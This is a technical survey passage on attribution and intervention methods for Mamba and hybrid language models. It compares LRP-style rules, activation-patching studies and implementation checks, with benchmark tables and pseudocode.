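The researchers fine-tuned Mamba models of three sizes on four text classification tasks: movie reviews (SST-2), short medical biographies, sentence pairs (SNLI) and emotions in tweets. For images, they used Vim-S on ImageNet. They removed input features in order of their scores, once from lowest to highest and once from highest to lowest, and tracked the logit of the predicted class. They then subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better.

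The table gives the results for the largest language model, Mamba-2.8B, and for Vim-S. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. "Basic LRP" uses the standard relevance rule in linear and convolution layers and freezes the normalization factor, but leaves out the three new rules.

| Method | Reviews | Biographies | Sentence pairs | Emotions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
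| Random | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −1.53 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −1.91 | −0.75 | −4.23 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 4.31 | 1.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 3.85 | 2.68 |
| Basic LRP | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 5.09 | 2.55 |
| **MambaLRP** | **1.16** | **7.08** | **0.90** | **5.64** | **4.72** |

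MambaLRP performs best in every column. This is also a reasonably fair test of the control path, because the model recomputes all its input-dependent parameters whenever the researchers remove a token, so a method that freezes those parameters could easily have failed.

On the text tasks, however, basic LRP accounts for 72 to 92% of the improvement over gradient times input in this table, compared with 54% on ImageNet. Freezing the normalization factor therefore seems to matter more for these language models than the three rules designed for Mamba do.

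Further tests switched off one rule at a time or froze the output gate instead of splitting the product. The review results here match the score for Mamba-130M.

| Version | Reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| No SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| No gate rule | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Output gate frozen | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| No rule for the recurrence | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The SiLU rule makes almost no difference, although SiLU clearly violates conservation. The rule for the recurrence matters most, but its effect depends on the other two. Basic LRP, which has none of the three rules, scores 2.55 on ImageNet, while the version with only the SiLU and gate rules scores 0.14. MambaLRP also uses a modified rule for Vim-S's convolutions, but that rule raises the score by only 0.03, so it does not explain the difference.

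Giving the control path a share of the score clearly helps at the output gate. Freezing the gate conserves the score, but leaving it without a rule ranks features better, even though this doubles the score. The half-rule does best, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that it preserves the direction of the gradient better than freezing does.

The same experiment is missing for $B$ and $C$. The ablation compares frozen parameters with the full gradient, which overcounts the output and also flows through every step size. It does not compare frozen parameters with a product split. A poor result for the full gradient therefore does not show that $B$ and $C$ should receive no attribution.

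Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a Mamba model find a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the right number, but MambaLRP attributed the answer to the room number. The researchers conclude that the model had relied on the wrong passage.

That may be true, but removing the room number and running the model again would be a more direct test. The frozen rule also gives the words around a number no credit for setting the parameters that store it or read it out, so it can show which number was copied but miss the phrase that caused the copying.

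The paper lists only practical limitations. MambaLRP must store activations and gradients, and it cannot run on proprietary models that do not expose their gradients. The paper does not discuss what the attributions miss when the parameters are frozen. Its faithfulness tests all score input features, so they do not show how well the method ranks channels or other internal components.

### Older rules for LSTM gates

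Researchers faced the same choice with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network that Mamba partly resembles. An LSTM updates a memory cell $c_t$ and reads it out through three gates:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ acts as the transition, the input gate $i_t$ controls writing, and the output gate $o_t$ controls reading. Each gate is a sigmoid of the current input and the previous output.

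In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed that when a gate multiplies a signal, all the relevance should go to the signal. Under this "signal-take-all" rule, an earlier input's score is its content multiplied by the forget gates applied since then, much as in Mamba with frozen parameters. MambaLRP uses essentially the same rule for the recurrence.

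*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the half-rule, a proportional rule that divides the score according to the values of the gate and the signal, and a variant of the proportional rule that uses their absolute values.

They first trained tiny LSTMs, with one memory cell each, to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence, and measured how much of the relevance was assigned to those numbers. They then removed up to three words per sentence from movie reviews that a larger LSTM had classified correctly. The last column shows the drop in accuracy, scaled so that 0 is the drop from removing random words and 100 is the drop from removing words chosen by measuring each one's effect on the predicted probability.

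| Rule | Relevance on the numbers, addition | Relevance on the numbers, subtraction | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | 97 |
| Half | 54% | 42% | −3 |
| Proportional | 18% | 15% | 15 |
| Proportional, absolute values | 18% | 15% | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 66 |

Signal-take-all performed much better, and the half-rule was no better than random at finding important words. This appears to be the opposite of the result for Mamba's output gate, but the two tests apply the rule in different places. MambaLRP uses the half-rule once per block and freezes the transitions. In an LSTM, the same rule would halve the score at every forget gate, so a word ten steps back would keep less than 0.1% of it. The addition results fit this explanation. With the half-rule, the correlation between a number and its relevance was 0.29 for the first number and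 0.51 for the second, whose relevance passed through fewer forget gates.

The proportional rule has a different weakness. It assigns very large scores of opposite sign when the gate and the signal nearly cancel. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is −0.49, their sum is 0.01, so the gate gets 50 times the score being divided and the signal gets −49 times.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for signal-take-all. They divided the score using a first-order expansion around the nearest point where the gated product is zero. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is. At that point, changing the gate doesn't change the product, so the gate's first-order share is zero.

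Applied to Mamba, this argument supports freezing the step size and the transitions, since softplus and the exponential are never zero either, but not $B$, $C$ or the output gate, all of which can be zero. The argument is untested for $B$ and $C$, but it agrees with MambaLRP's finding that freezing the output gate hurts.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also used signal-take-all, treating gates as weights that vary across time steps. According to Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, relevance propagation with this rule was one of the two best methods in the 2018 paper's test on subject-verb agreement.

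### What the control path does without credit

Signal-take-all explains what passed through a gate but not what opened it, because the inputs that determine the gate's value get no relevance for doing so. The 2017 paper responds to this objection by noting that the gate's value already determines how much of the signal is kept in the forward pass, and so affects the relevance that reaches the signal. This is correct, but it doesn't account for the inputs' influence on the gate.

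The later work by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues includes an example of the problem. In a simple game, an agent collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM trained to predict the final reward learned to remember the moneybag and use that memory to open the input gate for later coins.

Signal-take-all gave all the relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, without which the coins would have been worthless. The half-rule and the proportional rule both assigned relevance to the moneybag, though they lost some in the gate at the first time step. The paper shows only individual game sequences, but signal-take-all's failure follows directly from the rule. *RUDDER* (2018), which uses such scores to assign rewards to earlier actions, likewise warns that inconsistencies can arise when a model uses its gates but the gates get no relevance.

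The good results for signal-take-all on arithmetic also depended on network size, and got worse when the LSTM had more than one memory cell. The researchers suspect that larger networks use the gates to store the numbers themselves, in which case the division between content and control no longer holds. They suggest either using different product rules or changing the architecture, for example by fixing the forget gate at 1 and disconnecting the other gates from the external input. Such architectural changes are possible when training a small LSTM, but not when explaining an existing Mamba model.

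The objection may matter even more for component scores. In the dense models that Jantsch and colleagues tested, component scores needed more weight on the control paths than prompt-token scores did. MambaLRP gives the state-space parameters no weight, and it was tested only on prompt-token scores, where this is likely to do the least harm.

Splitting the score equally among the content, $B$ and $C$ would take only a small change to MambaLRP's code. The code would keep the step sizes and transitions detached, let gradients through $W_B x_t$ and $W_C x_t$, and then detach two thirds of the recurrence's output, excluding the skip term. Rerunning the removal tests would show whether giving $B$ and $C$ a share of the score helps, as it does for the output gate.

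## Intervention tests in state-space models

To test a score for a channel or a token-to-token path inside a state-space layer, a researcher has to change that channel or path and measure the effect. MambaLRP's tests changed only the model's input.

Most intervention studies of state-space language models aimed to locate the parts that store or move a piece of information, not to study attribution. They are still useful because they show which interventions are possible and what effects a good attribution score would have to predict.

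### Places to intervene

The possible interventions differ in how much else they change in the same layer:

| Unit | What the intervention replaces | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block output | the vector the block adds to the stream at one position | nothing |
| Gate or recurrence output | one factor of the gated product at one position | nothing |
| Single channel | one channel's output | nothing |
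| Convolution input | one token's vector before the convolution | content and parameters at that position and the next few |
| Convolution slice | what one position receives from a neighbour at a fixed distance | the parameters at the receiving position |
| Recurrent state | $h_t$ at one position | everything that later positions read from tokens up to $t$ |
| Token-to-token path | the term $W_{ts}x_s$ in the output $y_t$ | nothing |

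Patching one attention edge changes what one position receives from one other position. Patching a recurrent state changes much more, because the state is a running sum of everything the layer has written so far.

In the three-token example from the earlier sections, the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, and the output is 6.9. The state at position 2 is 2, half from token 1 and half from token 2. A second prompt with the same parameters and inputs of 0 and 2 at the first two positions also has a state of 2 at position 2, so patching that state into the first run changes nothing. Patching only token 1's path to the output lowers the output to 5.7, and patching only token 2's path raises it to 8.1. A real channel's state has several entries, so exact cancellation is unlikely, but a state patch still can't separate the two tokens' contributions.

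The experimenter cuts a single path by subtracting $W_{ts}x_s$ from $y_t$. The token's content stays in the state, so it can still affect later positions. With the parameters frozen, the layer's score drops by exactly the path's reverse-scan score. As with zeroing an expert, the test is informative only when later layers can change in response.

In an appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) describe a further problem caused by the convolution. In Mamba-2.8b, the convolution mixes each token with the three before it, so a token's information enters the recurrence at its own position and at the next three. When the researchers subtracted only the path from the token's own position, the model could often still use the token in copying and factual recall.

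The SiLU after the convolution makes it difficult to subtract the other three paths exactly. Freezing the SiLU's sigmoid would give each token a definite part to subtract, but Sharma and colleagues tested only the simpler version.

A coarser intervention replaces the token's vector before the convolution with an average vector. This blocks what the layer would pass from that token to all later ones. It also changes the token's step size, which affects how much of the earlier tokens' content survives. A drop in the right answer's probability can therefore come from the changed step size as well as from the loss of the token's content.

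### A circuit for indirect object identification

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied this task in Mamba-370m, using prompts that mention three people and then repeat two of them. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas". The model gets about 96% of these prompts right.

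The researchers changed a name in the prompt to make a corrupted version, then put activations from it into the clean run. Patching layer inputs had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48 layers, numbered from zero. To find which layers move information between tokens, they patched the convolution inputs at every position in every layer, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy was back to about 90%. Every set of restored layers they found included layers 15 and 39. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems to work mostly on each token separately.

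Layer 39 then got a closer look:

- *Convolution slices.* The patches that mattered were at the position after a name, in the slice that reads the previous token. The convolution moves each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it.
- *Recurrent state.* Patching the state changed the answer from the position after the altered name all the way to the last token. The recurrence makes this likely for any name that the layer remembers, because every later state still contains it.
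- *Block output.* Patching the vector that the layer adds to the stream mattered only at the last position.

Both results are needed because the state patches show when the name enters the memory and the output patches show where the layer uses it.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also overwrote names. For each name, they averaged the vectors entering layer 39's recurrence over 50 to 100 examples. They then subtracted the current name's average and added another name's, which switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much worse at the two positions where names repeat.

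This is strong evidence that the layer stores names in a roughly linear form, which suits methods that carry a linear target through it. But Mamba also computes $B$, $C$ and the step size from the overwritten vector, so the intervention changed both the content and the control path. The result doesn't show that the content alone identifies the name.

So far, these interventions only locate a mechanism. The last part of the study comes closer to testing attribution scores. It uses edge attribution patching, which scores the link from layer $i$ to a later layer $j$ as

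$$\text{score}_{i\to j} = \left(o_i^{\text{corrupted}} - o_i^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \nabla_j$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $\nabla_j$ is the gradient of the result with respect to the input of layer $j$. The researchers averaged the gradient over several mixtures of the two runs. They ranked the links by score and kept the fewest that gave at least 85% accuracy when they patched all the others.

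They then refined this graph with ACDC, a slower method that patches links one at a time and drops those with little effect. They also used ACDC to test individual parts of each layer, such as the convolution slices. The final circuit reached 88% accuracy on new prompts and a normalized logit difference of 0.84, where 1 is the clean run and 0 is the corrupted one.

The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search adds links until it reaches that level, and the full model would always reach it. A better test of the scores would compare the number of links needed to reach 85% with the number needed under a random ranking. The study plots scores alongside measured effects, but a rank correlation would be easier to interpret.

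When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso scored links separately at each token position, the selected graph included some links from layer 39 at earlier positions, with very low scores. Removing all of these links lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. This small drop is consistent with the links' low scores, although the researchers note that backup behaviour could also explain it.

The gradients in this test pass through the step sizes and the other parameters as well as the content, so the results are evidence about plain attribution patching in Mamba, not about MambaLRP, which freezes parameters. The results also cover only whole layers, not the ranking of channels within them.

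### How factual information moves

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to study factual recall in Mamba-2.8b. For each of 400 facts, such as the sport Michael Jordan played, they swapped in a subject with a different answer, such as Pelé. They then restored clean activations and measured the indirect effect, the share of the lost probability that this recovered.

Restoring the residual stream had strong effects in two places: at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The same happens in Transformers. For the parts of a block, the researchers restored ten layers at a time:

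| Restored part | Last subject token, early to middle layers | Last prompt token, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Block output | strong | strong |
| Recurrence output | weak | strong |
| Gate | weak, but its main effect is here | weaker |

Transformers divide computation more clearly than Mamba models do, using separate attention and feed-forward blocks. A Mamba block has no separate feed-forward part, and its output is the product of a gate and a recurrence, so restoring only one of these factors leaves the other at its corrupted value.

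Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran the experiment in reverse, restoring the residual stream at the subject but holding the gate, the recurrence output or the block output at its corrupted values in all layers. Before about layer 27, holding any of the three clearly reduced the effect of the restoration. The block output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the recurrence. So the gate matters more than restoring it alone suggests, which fits MambaLRP's result that an attribution method should give the output gate some of the score.

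In a third experiment, the researchers replaced Mamba's computation from subject to answer with one linear map per type of fact, based on derivatives averaged over five examples. The maps gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 types, compared with 11 for Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size. On this measure, Mamba is about as close to linear as a Transformer. The result is relevant to linear methods in general, although attribution methods have an easier task because they linearize the model separately for each prompt.

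Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut paths between individual tokens, despite the difficulty with the convolution. They set the hidden attention weight from one token to another to zero in nine consecutive layers and measured the change in the right answer's probability. They tested models including Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all their main models answered correctly.

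In all the models, cutting the paths from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly reduced the probability. Unlike the state-space models, GPT-2 relied on the first token of the prompt. It also relied on the words that express the relation mainly in its early layers, while the state-space models relied on them only in later layers.

The last result seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues, but the two studies blocked different paths. Sharma and colleagues blocked everything the non-subject tokens in Mamba-2.8b passed to any later token, and the probability fell by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Endy and colleagues cut only the paths to the last token. Information from the relation words may first reach the tokens in between and then pass from them to the last token. An attribution method that follows only direct paths to the last token would miss the first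 step.

Endy and colleagues answer the concern about the convolution by noting that their simple method reproduces the patterns known from Transformers, but this doesn't rule out leaks. If the layers that recall facts store words one position late, as layer 39 does with names in Mamba-370m, cutting the paths from the subject's positions misses its last token, and cutting the paths from the relation words also removes part of the subject. This could explain some of the state-space models' apparent dependence on relation words.

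A large drop after cutting a path is better evidence than a small one, because when the drop is small, the same information may have arrived through the next position.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. It also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba. They leave explaining the increase to future work.

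The cut may make the model more confident in whatever answer it already prefers. Because the model answers every prompt correctly, this would look the same as better recall. Repeating the experiment on questions that the model gets wrong would separate the two explanations. If removing the path reduces the norm of the residual stream, the final normalization would also scale up everything that remains. A method that freezes the normalization factor would not predict that effect.

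The same study also sorted channels by how slowly their states decay, then cut the subject's paths in only the slowest third or only the fastest third. Cuts in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cuts in all channels, while cuts in the fastest third had little or no effect.

Frozen attribution would give the same ranking without an experiment, because a fast channel retains little of the subject by the last token. The result is reassuring, but comparing two large groups of channels is a weak test of how well a method ranks individual channels.

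Both studies of factual recall used interventions only to locate the mechanism, and neither computed attribution scores. Endy and colleagues' cuts would still make a good test of the reverse scan, because each cut removes a term to which the scan assigns a score. They acknowledge that their method affects nine layers at once, which is a large part of a small model (37.5% of the layers in Mamba-130M). A test of individual scores would have to cut paths one layer at a time.

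### Associative recall

State-space models can also reach an answer by a different mechanism than Transformers do. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained several architectures on associative recall. In this task, the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then sees one key again and must produce its value.

Only Transformers and Based, a recurrent architecture, fully succeeded at recalling the value paired with a key. Mamba and DeltaNet came close, while two older designs, H3 and Hyena, failed. Arora and colleagues then used causal interventions to find out how each model performs the task. Transformers and Based use induction, in which one layer attaches each key to the value after it and a later layer looks up the match. The other state-space models seem to form the association only at the last position, in a single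 layer. The same difference appeared on a harder task with hierarchical structure.

This study also uses interventions to locate a mechanism, not to test attribution scores. But the mechanism it describes would be a problem for attribution methods that freeze the parameters in the control path. Within a single layer, the repeated key can affect which value the layer retrieves only through this path, most naturally through the readout $C_t$, so these methods would give the key no credit for that effect.

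DeltaNet and Mamba also show that similar accuracy on a task does not guarantee a similar mechanism, since both nearly match the Transformer's accuracy. Attribution rules that work well on a Transformer should therefore be tested separately on a state-space model, even when both models give the same answers.

### Token-to-token scores without interventions

Pitorro and Treviso compared LaTIM's token-to-token scores with expected patterns but did not test the scores by changing the model. In their copying experiment, which they call a faithfulness evaluation, models with 13 million parameters learn to repeat a string of 50 tokens. The expected pattern includes the source token and its neighbours on both sides, which allows for shifts like the one in layer 39.

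On Mamba-2, LaTIM's simplest version recovered 74% of the expected token pairs, compared with 39% for hidden attention. On Mamba-1, it recovered 27%, compared with 22% for hidden attention. Either LaTIM misses most of the relevant paths in Mamba-1, or the model copies tokens in some other way. Cutting the highest-scored paths and checking whether the model still copies the token would show which.

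The translation test is also insensitive to errors in the scores, so scores that only roughly describe a layer's computation can agree with human word alignments about as well as exact ones. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, LaTIM's approximation error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Yet the alignment error was only 0.01 higher than in the version retrained without the SiLU, where the split is exact.

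Pitorro and Treviso also used LaTIM to explain failures. They tested pretrained Mamba-2 models on finding the number that belongs to a given key in a long text with several keys. In one case, the 370-million-parameter model returned 4612365 instead of 5661907, and LaTIM's scores showed that the model did not focus consistently on the right key. In another task, which was to list the most frequent words in a text, the scores for repeated words faded with distance.

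The researchers suggest that this sparse and fading focus may cause Mamba's problems with long texts. This is plausible because the states do decay, but the decay could make the scores fade even if it doesn't cause the mistakes. A direct test would be to strengthen the right key's contribution to the state and check whether the answer improves.

### Reference-based scores in an image model

The most direct comparison of scores and interventions inside a state-space layer comes from MambaLIFT, a method for the image classifier VMamba. Kakati and Puhan explain the difference between the model's output on an image and on a reference, such as an image of random noise. For a product $ab$ whose factors change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ from their reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, the rule is

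$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\Delta b + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect. If both reference values are zero, this is the equal product split. A similar rule with three factors covers the step size, $B$ and the content.

MambaLIFT also uses the reference to fix the ratio rule's failure for softplus, by dividing the change in output by the change in input. If a token moves the input to softplus from −2 to 0, the step size rises from 0.13 to 0.69, so the ratio is 0.28. This ratio is always positive, as it should be for an increasing function.

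On 1,000 new images, MambaLIFT separated important from unimportant pixels slightly better than MambaLRP, scoring 4.16 versus 3.88 on the smaller VMamba and 3.81 versus 3.72 on the larger one. The advantage mostly disappeared when the test blurred pixels instead of replacing them with the mean colour.

The choice of reference seems to account for much of MambaLIFT's gain. On the images used for tuning, MambaLIFT scored at most 3.83 with a mean-colour reference, while MambaLRP scored up to 3.85. MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP only with noise references, reaching 4.10. It also takes about three seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP.

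Kakati and Puhan then tested the scores of individual mechanisms. They set a mechanism back to its reference value in one block at a time, let the rest of the model respond, and measured the drop in the output. The table gives the rank correlation between this drop and the mechanism's score, using noise references.

| Mechanism | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Content written to the state | 0.29 |
| Step size | 0.25 |
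| $B$ | 0.13 |
| $C$ | −0.16 |
| Step size, $B$ and $C$ together | −0.09 |
| Memory carried between positions | −0.11 |
| Whole state-space module | 0.24 |

Even the best of these correlations is modest, although MambaLIFT's scores add up almost perfectly. The method attributed 30% of the output difference to memory, but removing memory from all blocks raised the output on average instead of lowering it. For tiny changes, the scores matched the effects to within 0.14%, so the errors come from large changes, where the factors interact and later layers respond.

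These numbers do not show how well such scores would work in a language model. The tested VMamba models have only one state entry per channel and no output gate, and they scan each image in four directions instead of processing text from left to right. An image of random noise also has no obvious equivalent in text. For a language model, a natural reference would be the corrupted prompt from activation patching, such as the same sentence with one name changed. The experimenter could then set $B$, $C$ or the step size to its value in that prompt and compare the effect with the score.

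## Combining the rules in one backward pass

Many recent open models combine attention, recurrent layers and experts, so explaining a single prediction requires most of the rules above. Some also contain operations that none of these rules cover.

### Two hybrid designs

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them per token. Its 52 layers are 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes a model with the same design. Each expert layer runs 2 shared experts and 6 of 128 routed experts, and computes gate weights with a sigmoid (NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025).

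Its experts use a squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU, so their neurons have no separate gate. The ratio rule still works, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)^2$ is $s$ times $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. At $s = 3$ the output is 9. Multiplying $s$ by the frozen ratio of 3 gives 9, while multiplying it by the ordinary derivative of 6 would give 18.

The larger Nemotron 3 Super adds two linear maps, one before the experts and one after. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that the layer compresses each token's vector from 4,096 to 1,024 entries, runs 22 of 512 experts on it, and expands their combined output again. A backward pass applies the transpose of the expansion before it scores the experts, and the transpose of the compression afterwards. The router and the shared expert take the full vector as input.

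Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, with SwiGLU experts throughout. The Qwen Team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), describes several operations that need changes to the rules:

- *Decay.* Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole state by a factor $\alpha_t$ at each token, in addition to the delta rule's targeted erasing. The reverse scan becomes $\eta_s = \alpha_{s+1}\left(\eta_{s+1} - \beta_{s+1}k_{s+1}(k_{s+1}\cdot\eta_{s+1})\right) + q_s\tau_s$.
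- *Output gate.* The gate is a sigmoid instead of a SiLU. A sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so the ratio rule fails, and the simplest choice is to freeze the gate. MambaLRP ranked features better when the output gate got a share of the score, but that result was for a SiLU gate.
- *Sparse attention.* Each position attends to at most 512 blocks of four earlier tokens, plus the tokens of an unfinished block. The choice of blocks is discrete, like expert selection, so the method freezes it too.
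- *Residual stream.* The model keeps four parallel residual vectors, called branches, instead of one.

In the last case, a layer adds its output $y$ to each branch $R_c$ with an input-dependent weight $s_c$. The next layer reads an average of the four branches after normalizing each one and multiplying it by a gate $G_c$. With these weights and gates frozen, the backward pass carries one target $T_c$ per branch. Components are scored against the weighted sum of the four, and the target $d$ that the layer returns goes back to every branch:

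$$t = \sum_{c=1}^{4} s_c\,T_c, \qquad T_c \leftarrow T_c + \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{G_c\odot\gamma_c\odot d}{\mathrm{rms}(R_c)}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the branch's learned normalization weight and $\mathrm{rms}(R_c)$ its normalization factor.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below covers a model with an ordinary residual stream, such as Nemotron 3 Nano. If a layer contains both a token-mixing block and an expert block, each block counts as one step of the loop.

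```
FORWARD: run the prompt once and store
  every layer   normalization factors
  attention     queries, keys, values, attention weights
  Mamba-2       recurrence inputs, decays, B, C, states,
                SiLU ratios, output gate
  experts       selected experts, router scores, gate weights,
                pre-activations (and contents, if gated)

BACKWARD:
  t = u at the predicting position, 0 elsewhere
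  carry t through the frozen final normalization
  for each layer, from last to first:
      score each component: (its output) · t
      if attention:
          d = weighted value, query and key paths
      if experts:
          d = weighted neuron paths of the selected experts
              + router path + shared experts
      if Mamba-2:
          carry t through the output projection and normalization
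          split it at the output gate
          run the reverse scan
          d = weighted content, B and C paths + skip term
          carry d through the SiLU ratios and the convolution
          add the gate path to d
      carry d through the layer's frozen normalization
      t = t + d
  score each prompt token: (its embedding) · t
```

The method has to score a layer's components before it updates $t$, because the components write to the stream above the point where the layer reads from it. It doesn't need to store output vectors for neurons, because it can compute their scores from the stored values and the model's weights.

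Automatic differentiation can do the backward half. The code replaces each product $ab$ with an expression that has the same value but a different gradient, where square brackets mark a detached quantity:

$$ab \;\rightarrow\; \mu\,a\,[b] + (1-\mu)\,[a]\,b$$

After these changes, the gradient of the target logit at each layer's output is the effective target. MambaLRP's code does this for $\mu = 0.5$ at the output gate.

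Only some of the steps come from published methods:

| Step | Origin | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, SwiGLU neurons, component scores | target propagation | dense models |
| Softmax derivative for gate weights | AttnLRP | prompt tokens in Mixtral |
| Adjustable router weight, sigmoid routers | derived here | nothing |
| Frozen recurrence, SiLU gate split in half | MambaLRP | input features in Mamba |
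| Shares for $B$ and $C$ | derived here | nothing |
| Squared ReLU, compressed experts, residual branches | derived here | nothing |

### Kernels and memory

Fast implementations use fused kernels, which compute a whole operation in on-chip memory and write out only the result. For a recurrence, the result is the output and sometimes the final state, but not the states in between. Attention has the same problem. For example, the Qwen Team's training kernel for sparse attention does not store intermediate results.

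If all state-space parameters are frozen, the missing states do not matter. The code detaches the parameters before it calls the kernel, and the kernel's backward pass returns the target for the content. To give $B$ and $C$ a share, the code can call the kernel three times, leaving a different input attached each time, and take the weighted sum of the outputs. Some kernels fuse the convolution and the output gate with the recurrence, and the code has to replace these kernels with separate operations.

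A hand-written backward pass needs the states for the $C$ path, as does any experiment that scores or patches them. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory. The table counts the numbers per token in one layer, using the dimensions in NVIDIA's reports, including *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Stored values | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
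| Activations of the experts that run | 14,848 | 64,512 | 122,880 |

For a 4,000-token prompt, storing the states of Nano's 23 Mamba-2 layers would take about 96 GB at 16-bit precision, more than the model's weights (63 GB). The backward pass needs only one layer's states at a time, so it can rerun each layer's recurrence when it reaches that layer, which takes about 4 GB. Saving the state every 128 tokens and recomputing the rest in chunks would reduce memory use further. Nano's expert activations for the same prompt take under 3 GB across all layers.

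### Weights from dense models

The split weights are harder to transfer than the code. In an extended test on indirect object identification with Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues varied the split weights for attention and feed-forward layers separately. An even split scored 88. Moving 90% of the feed-forward weight to the gates raised the score to 153, while every change they tried to the balance between values and attention weights lowered it.

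On this task, the benefit of emphasizing the control path came from the feed-forward gates. Nemotron's experts have no such gates, so their only control path is the router, which chooses among whole networks instead of scaling single neurons. A high gate weight in a dense model is therefore not a good reason to give the router a high weight. Until someone runs the same sweep on a hybrid, it seems best to keep step sizes frozen and report component rankings for several router weights.

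### Two checks for an implementation

The first check measures conservation in each layer separately. Let $\bar{x}_p$ be the layer's normalized input at position $p$, $y_p$ its output, $t_p$ the target at the output and $d_p$ the target that the backward rule returns for $\bar{x}_p$. The conservation error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\left|\sum_p \bar{x}_p\cdot d_p - \sum_p y_p\cdot t_p\right|}{\sum_p \left|y_p\cdot t_p\right|}$$

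If a layer has bias terms on its content path, the first sum must also include their scores. Using random vectors for $t_p$ helps, because a real target may barely involve some of the layer's components.

With the control path frozen, the error should be zero up to rounding for every layer type. It should also be zero for a SwiGLU product split and for shares given to $B$ and $C$. The softmax rule for attention and routers loses part of the score by design, so a nonzero error there is expected. For other operations, the ratio of the returned score to the output score often identifies the mistake:

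| Ratio | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 2 | squared ReLU differentiated instead of using the ratio rule |
| 2 | both factors of a gated product given full weight |
| 3 | content, $B$ and $C$ all given full weight (skip term excluded) |
| 0.5 | half the weight on Gated DeltaNet's queries, with their normalization left unfrozen |

The last one happens because Gated DeltaNet scales its queries to length one. Making the unscaled query longer then changes nothing, so its gradient times input is zero. Freezing the scaling factor fixes this.

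The second check puts all the weight on the content path, freezes everything else and tries to reconstruct the target logit. The whole model is then linear apart from bias terms, so at every depth $l$

$$\text{logit} = \sum_p x_p^{(l)}\cdot t_p^{(l)} + \text{bias terms above layer } l$$

At $l = 0$, the sum contains only the prompt tokens' scores. If the logit is 12.0 and the total is 12.0 at layer 30 but 10.7 at layer 29, the rule for layer 30 is wrong. This check works best at 32-bit precision, because rounding errors build up over many layers. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the total also has to include the scores of embeddings for short token sequences, which the model takes from a separate table and adds to the stream at layer 2.

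The total can be correct even when individual scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel. To test a single component, the user can subtract its output in the frozen model and run the remaining layers. The logit should fall by exactly that component's score. These checks do not test faithfulness, because the frozen model may respond very differently from the real one.

The Qwen Team splits each block's input among all earlier blocks, with gates and normalization frozen, and presents the split as exact because each block's shares sum to one within $3\times10^{-8}$. But each share is the length of one contribution divided by the sum of all the lengths, so the shares would sum to one even if the contributions were wrong. The algebra does look correct, but a better test would be to add up the contribution vectors and compare the result with the block's actual input.

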